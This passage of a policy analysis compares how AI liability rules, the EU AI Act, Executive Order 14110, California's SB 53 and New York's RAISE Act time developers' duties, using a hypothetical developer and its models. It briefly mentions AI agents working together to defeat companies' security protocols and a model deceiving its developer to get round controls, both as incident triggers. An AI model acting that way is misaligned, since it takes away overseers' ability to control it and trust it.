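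The July version of the FRONTIER Act set fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Representative Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026). A year of maximum fines for one violation comes to $365 million, which would ruin many small developers but is about 0.7% of annual revenue for a company that brings in $50 billion. Anthropic's June framework would instead tie penalties to a company's global revenue and raise them for repeated violations, which would deter the largest developers better.

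### Paying for harm afterwards

Liability comes after the other remedies and depends least on tests. If Heron breaks into a hospital's network, a court can assess the damage without determining how capable Heron was before release. Liability can also cover a company's internal use of a model, because victims outside the company can sue regardless of how the harm began.

Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced a bill in October 2026 that would make developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking incidents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). The bill includes criminal as well as civil liability. Criminal punishment is hard to defend when a model does something nobody expected, but easy to defend when the developer saw a dangerous result and released the model anyway. The SAFE AI Act would also hold developers liable when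 their models take unintended actions that harm third parties.

Test results can help establish liability. Once Larkfield has a report showing that Heron completes the attack 60% of the time, it can hardly tell a court that an attack was unforeseeable. That gives Larkfield another reason not to test, so a law that relies on negligence should also require testing.

Liability is limited by what Larkfield can pay, which was $600 million in the earlier example. Suppose releasing Heron would bring in $100 million, with a 1% chance of a catastrophe that does $20 billion of damage. The expected harm is $200 million but Larkfield's expected liability is only $6 million, so it would have a strong financial reason to release Heron even if the courts worked perfectly.

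Compulsory insurance could correct this. An insurer that had to cover the full $20 billion would charge at least $200 million, and Larkfield would then drop the release. But few insurers would take on a risk that large with so little past data, and a law that accepted a $1 billion policy would leave most of the problem unsolved.

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil suggested another approach in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Courts would award extra damages when a model causes a smaller harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, so that developers pay for the large risk while they still can. If Heron had a 50% chance of causing such a smaller incident, a penalty of about $390 million would make up the missing $194 million of expected liability. To set that penalty, a court would have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that didn't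 happen, probably with less information than the people who tested the model had.

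## How existing laws time their duties

Most of the American proposals described so far are bills or drafts, so nobody has had to comply with them yet. The EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act have been enacted, and Executive Order 14110 was issued and later revoked. These four show what governments have settled on. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, says SB 53 inspired both the New York and Illinois frameworks.

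### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act places its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on providers of models "with systemic risk". A provider is, roughly, a developer that puts a model on the EU market. Formally, a model belongs to this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", defined as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. But the Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has such capabilities, so a developer can usually tell from its compute whether the rule applies.

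The two-week period for notifying the European Commission can start as soon as the developer knows that its model will meet the condition. According to a passage in the Act's preamble, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, training takes considerable planning, including the allocation of compute in advance, so providers can know before training is complete that they will cross the threshold. This leaves open whether they can know before training starts. The Commission goes further in its 2025 guidelines and tells developers to make the estimate before the large pretraining run. If Larkfield completes its estimate for Heron 20 days before the run, it has to send the notice at least six days before the run starts. The EU therefore has a requirement before training, although planned compute triggers it and Larkfield can meet it in a few hours.

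A model can also join the class without crossing the threshold. Suppose Larkfield trims Heron to 9.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but Heron still matches the best existing models on day 95, and Larkfield gets the test results showing this on day 110. According to the European Commission's *Article 52*, the two-week notice period can also start when a model meets the condition. On a literal reading, Larkfield's notice was due on day 109, a day before Larkfield knew that it owed one. The notice problem therefore occurs in an enacted law, although here it arises during training rather than before it, and concerns a form rather than a $30 million facility. The Commission seems very unlikely to fine anyone for this, but the text would be better if the two weeks began only when the developer knew, or should have known, that the model met the condition.

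The Commission can also designate models itself, including models below the compute threshold, using criteria such as performance and usage (EY, 2025). It may also designate a model for which it should have received a notice but didn't, according to the text in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 52 AI Act*. Such a designation is similar to the letter naming Heron in an earlier example. Larkfield would know whether it had received one, and the Commission could wait until Heron existed before deciding.

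A provider above the threshold can try to rebut the presumption, but it must submit its arguments with the notice. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024) notes that these arguments must be "sufficiently substantiated" and rest on the model's specific characteristics. Larkfield would find this hard six days before training, when its only evidence about Heron comes from plans and small experimental models. It needs an upper bound on Heron's capabilities, which forecasts are particularly bad at providing. Better evidence arrives later, but a provider whose model the Commission has designated must wait six months before asking for a reassessment, and must then bring new evidence.

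Once a model is in the class, its provider has to evaluate it, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the model and its hardware from attack. The Act doesn't specify when most of these duties must be carried out. The guidelines treat a model's lifecycle as beginning with the large pretraining run, so Larkfield should plan to have its security ready by Heron's first day of training.

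The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) supplies many of the missing dates. Signing it is voluntary, but signatories can rely on it to show that they comply with the Act. Under its safety and security chapter, a developer completes a written framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release. If Larkfield sent its notice six days before the run, it would have until about day 22 of training. In the framework, the developer sets out risk tiers, based largely on capabilities, and estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have already reached. A developer can comply with this duty to forecast capabilities even if the forecast turns out to be wrong.

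During training, signatories run fairly light tests at "trigger points", which they may define by time, compute or stage of development, among other things. Unlike the 2025 draft, the final text lets developers decide how far apart to space these tests. Developers may continue developing, releasing or using a model only if they find its risks acceptable. After Heron's jump to 95% of the attack steps on day 105, this rule could therefore block further post-training as well as release. A full report on the model is normally due by the time it goes on the market.

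The guidelines also cover companies that modify someone else's model. Such a company generally becomes a provider if it uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original, which for Heron means more than 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At Heim and Koessler's price for compute, a company that spent $5 million training Heron on attack techniques would use about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP and become a provider. A company that did the same for $1 million would not become a provider, no matter how dangerous the resulting model was.

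Models that a company never releases are mostly outside these rules. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that the Act regulates models placed on the EU market, and that its definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. The internal research model that was the main cause of the Hugging Face breach would probably have been exempt, because OpenAI never intended to release it.

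The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, left this timetable largely unchanged. It postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems, which cover uses such as hiring and medical devices, to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Act allowed the Commission to start fining their providers a year later.

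### Executive Order 14110

President Biden's October 2023 executive order combined capability and compute in much the same way. It defined a "dual-use foundation model" partly as one that performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons. Larkfield couldn't have applied that definition before training. But until the Commerce Department set more detailed technical conditions, the reporting duties applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

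The order required companies to report "on an ongoing basis" their planned and current training runs, how they protected the training process and the parameters, who held the parameters, and how the models did in safety tests. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule that would have required quarterly reports covering plans for the next six months, but it never finalised the rule. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

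Heron would have been exempt unless Larkfield trained it mainly on biological sequences. A developer above the threshold would have had to disclose its plans before training and its test results once it had them. The order's reporting rules did not require the developer to stop, however bad those results were.

### California's SB 53

California's law, in force since January 2026, keeps the order's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. It covers models trained with more compute than that, counting compute used for any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Heron is far below the threshold, so the law places no duties on Larkfield for it. Suppose Larkfield then plans a much larger model, Osprey, which will take 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP over 90 days, and that Larkfield earned $700 million in the previous calendar year.

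The definition of a "frontier developer", in the text reproduced by AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), includes anyone who has "initiated the training of" a frontier model and "intends to use" enough compute. The law therefore covers Larkfield from the start of Osprey's training run. Without this wording, Larkfield could stay outside the law until Osprey crosses 10²⁶ FLOP on day 60, two thirds of the way through the run. The law does not cover a company that has only reserved chips and drawn up plans, unless the company has trained a frontier model before, but such a company can see months ahead that the law will apply.

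Because its revenue exceeds $500 million, Larkfield is also a "large frontier developer" and must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The law has no grace period for newcomers, so Larkfield should have the framework ready when Osprey's training starts. The framework must describe, among other things, how Larkfield secures unreleased parameters, uses outside assessors and manages risks from internal use. It must also describe the thresholds Larkfield uses to decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and how it applies safeguards based on the results.

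Larkfield chooses those thresholds itself. If its framework commits it to pausing training when a checkpoint completes the ten-step attack half the time, and Osprey does so on day 40, Larkfield must pause because the law requires it to follow its own framework. Larkfield wrote the rule, so it has little basis to claim it lacked notice. *Trust but Verify* describes the approach as trusting companies to design their risk management and letting government bodies verify their claims. The aim is to gather evidence while policymakers are still unsure what to require, since acting too soon could entrench ineffective rules and waiting could leave the public exposed.

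The weakness is that Larkfield can choose undemanding thresholds. It may also be tempted to ignore strict ones. At Heim and Koessler's price, Osprey's chips cost about $1.2 million a day, and the maximum civil penalty is $1 million per violation. If the state counted the failure to pause as a single violation, the penalty would be less than the cost of leaving the chips idle for one day.

Other duties are tied to release. Before or when it releases Osprey, Larkfield must publish a transparency report with summaries of its risk assessments and their results. Giving the model to an outside evaluator doesn't count as release. The rules on internal use cover some of what the European rules miss. Larkfield must review its assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to use Osprey extensively inside the company. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment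 of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it sets.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Theft of a model's parameters or loss of control of the model counts only if it leads to death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get round controls can count even if nobody is injured, but only if it happens outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A breach like the one at Hugging Face, in which nobody was hurt, might not have to be reported unless it met the conditions for deception or caused damage on a catastrophic scale.

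If Larkfield had earned only $400 million, it would still have to report incidents and publish a shorter transparency report, but it wouldn't need a framework. SB 53's civil penalties also apply only to large developers. Even a large developer doesn't have to publish a transparency report for every model. If most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, as Kaplan says, SB 53 required no transparency reports for them.

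One section of the law nearly states the notice premise. By 1 January 2027, and annually after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions. It must consider how far people can determine "before beginning to train or deploy" a model whether the law will cover them, with the aim of letting them determine this earlier. It must also consider how simple the definitions are and whether outsiders can verify them. A definition based on capabilities would do badly on the first criterion and probably on all three. The department can only advise. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the Legislature must adopt any change.

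### New York's RAISE Act

New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed an agreed amendment the following March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The earlier version would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amendment replaced that version with a text much closer to California's. The New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026) now has the same compute threshold, revenue test and wording about initiating training as California's law. Heron is exempt here too, but Osprey is covered if Larkfield develops, releases or operates it even partly in New York.

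The amended law adds a requirement that resembles a licence to train. Under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), no large frontier developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement and payment of its share of the regulator's costs. A company training its first frontier model doesn't become a frontier developer until the run begins, but it would then be in breach immediately unless it had already filed, so in effect it has to file before training.

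The statement must give the company's name, addresses, main owners and contacts. It doesn't have to describe Osprey's capabilities or planned compute, and the law gives the regulator no grounds for refusing a complete statement. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day plus any unpaid costs. Over Osprey's 90-day run, the daily penalty would total $90,000, compared with about $105 million for the compute. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that registration opened in November.

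New York is stricter than California about incidents. Developers must report one within 72 hours of determining that it has happened or learning enough to reasonably believe it has. The second trigger is a sensible way to cover the middle of the three moments, when a developer can know something, because Larkfield can't delay the deadline by putting off a formal conclusion. Fines reach $3 million for repeated violations. The regulator may also add reporting requirements without new legislation, so it might be able to require notice of planned training runs.

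### California's next steps

On 18 November 2026, Newsom released recommendations for strengthening California's law. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), which summarizes them, calls for standards set by the state instead of by companies, and for independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Developers would also need verified plans for shutting their models down, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The recommendations followed September's *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026), which cited AI agents working, sometimes together, to defeat companies' security protocols.

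Mandatory testing during training would fit the argument well, because Larkfield would know in advance that it had to test and could wait for the results before adding safeguards. State standards would also stop it from choosing its own thresholds. An emergency shutdown order is a trigger nobody can overlook, though it can't undo a theft.

The proposed power to cap recursive self-improvement is harder to classify. The summary describes this as a scenario in which a model can design its own successor without human input, and proposes a cap on both its "development and use". Larkfield can decide whether to use a model this way, but a limit on developing such a model depends on the model's capabilities. If officials applied that limit before training, Larkfield might have no way of knowing whether it covered Osprey. The drafters could avoid this problem by instead limiting the share of research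 that a developer hands over to AI, or the compute it spends on such work.

These recommendations aren't law. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, 2026). State lawmakers have already presented bills for 2027, including the Keeping Human Control of AI Act (White, *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*). Mowshowitz writes in *RTFB* (2026) that this bill, SB 27, would limit the compute companies use for AI research, delay the use of new models in that research and potentially set absolute limits on capability advances. He supports the bill but expects some very good objections to its main provisions. The compute limits and the delay are easy to reconcile with the notice premise. A capability limit would also be easy to reconcile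 if it took effect once a test showed that a model had reached it, but not if it made starting a training run a violation.

### Compute before training, capabilities later

The table shows when the duties under each set of rules fall due. The European column includes the voluntary code.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Executive Order 14110 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force; model rules apply since August 2025 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Revoked January 2025 |
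| Trigger | High-impact capabilities, presumed above 10²⁵ FLOP; or designation | Over 10²⁶ FLOP; more duties if revenue exceeds $500 million | Same as California | Over 10²⁶ FLOP (10²³ for biological sequence data) |
| When the developer can know | Before training for compute; after tests for capabilities; on receipt for designation | Before training | Before training | Before training |
| Before training | Notice, if the developer knows early enough | Framework, in practice | Disclosure statement and framework, in practice | Report on planned training |
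| During training | Security and risk assessment; under the code, a framework and regular tests | Follow the framework; update it yearly | Same as California; renew the statement every two years | Continuing reports |
| Internal use | Little coverage of models never meant for the market | Risk summaries, normally every three months | Same, on a schedule the regulator accepts | No separate duty |
| Release | Evaluation; under the code, a full model report | Transparency report | Transparency report | No separate duty |
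| Incidents | Without undue delay | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | No separate duty |
| Effect of a later capability finding | Can bring a smaller model in; may require safeguards or a halt | Whatever the developer's framework provides | Same as California | Developer reports test results |
| Heron (1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP) | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

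None of these rules makes a duty before training depend on a capability that only training can reveal. The AI Act comes closest, because its two-week period could start before training if Larkfield somehow knew that a model below the threshold would match the best in the world. But the argument is about developers that can't know this until they train the model.

This pattern fits the argument but is only weak evidence that it persuaded lawmakers. They had other reasons to prefer compute, which is easier to check. New York's governor and legislature also negotiated away a stricter rule that would have applied at release, where the argument has no force. California's instruction to its Department of Technology is better evidence because it names early knowledge as a goal.

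The duties before training are also light. Larkfield has to send a notice, file a form or write a framework. Security is the one expensive precaution that has to be ready before anyone can test a model, but the laws are vague about how much is required. The AI Act requires an "adequate" level of protection. California and New York require a large developer to describe and follow its own security practices but set no minimum. Larkfield could therefore comply with both states' laws while training Osprey on modestly protected servers, as long as its framework described that level of protection.

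The argument against capability triggers applies only before training, but California and New York also don't let a capability found after training bring a smaller model under their rules. When Larkfield learns on day 110 that Heron completes the whole attack 60% of the time, it gains no new duties under either law, because Heron was trained with too little compute. The EU's rules already cover Heron, and the EU could designate it even if Larkfield had used less compute to stay below the threshold.
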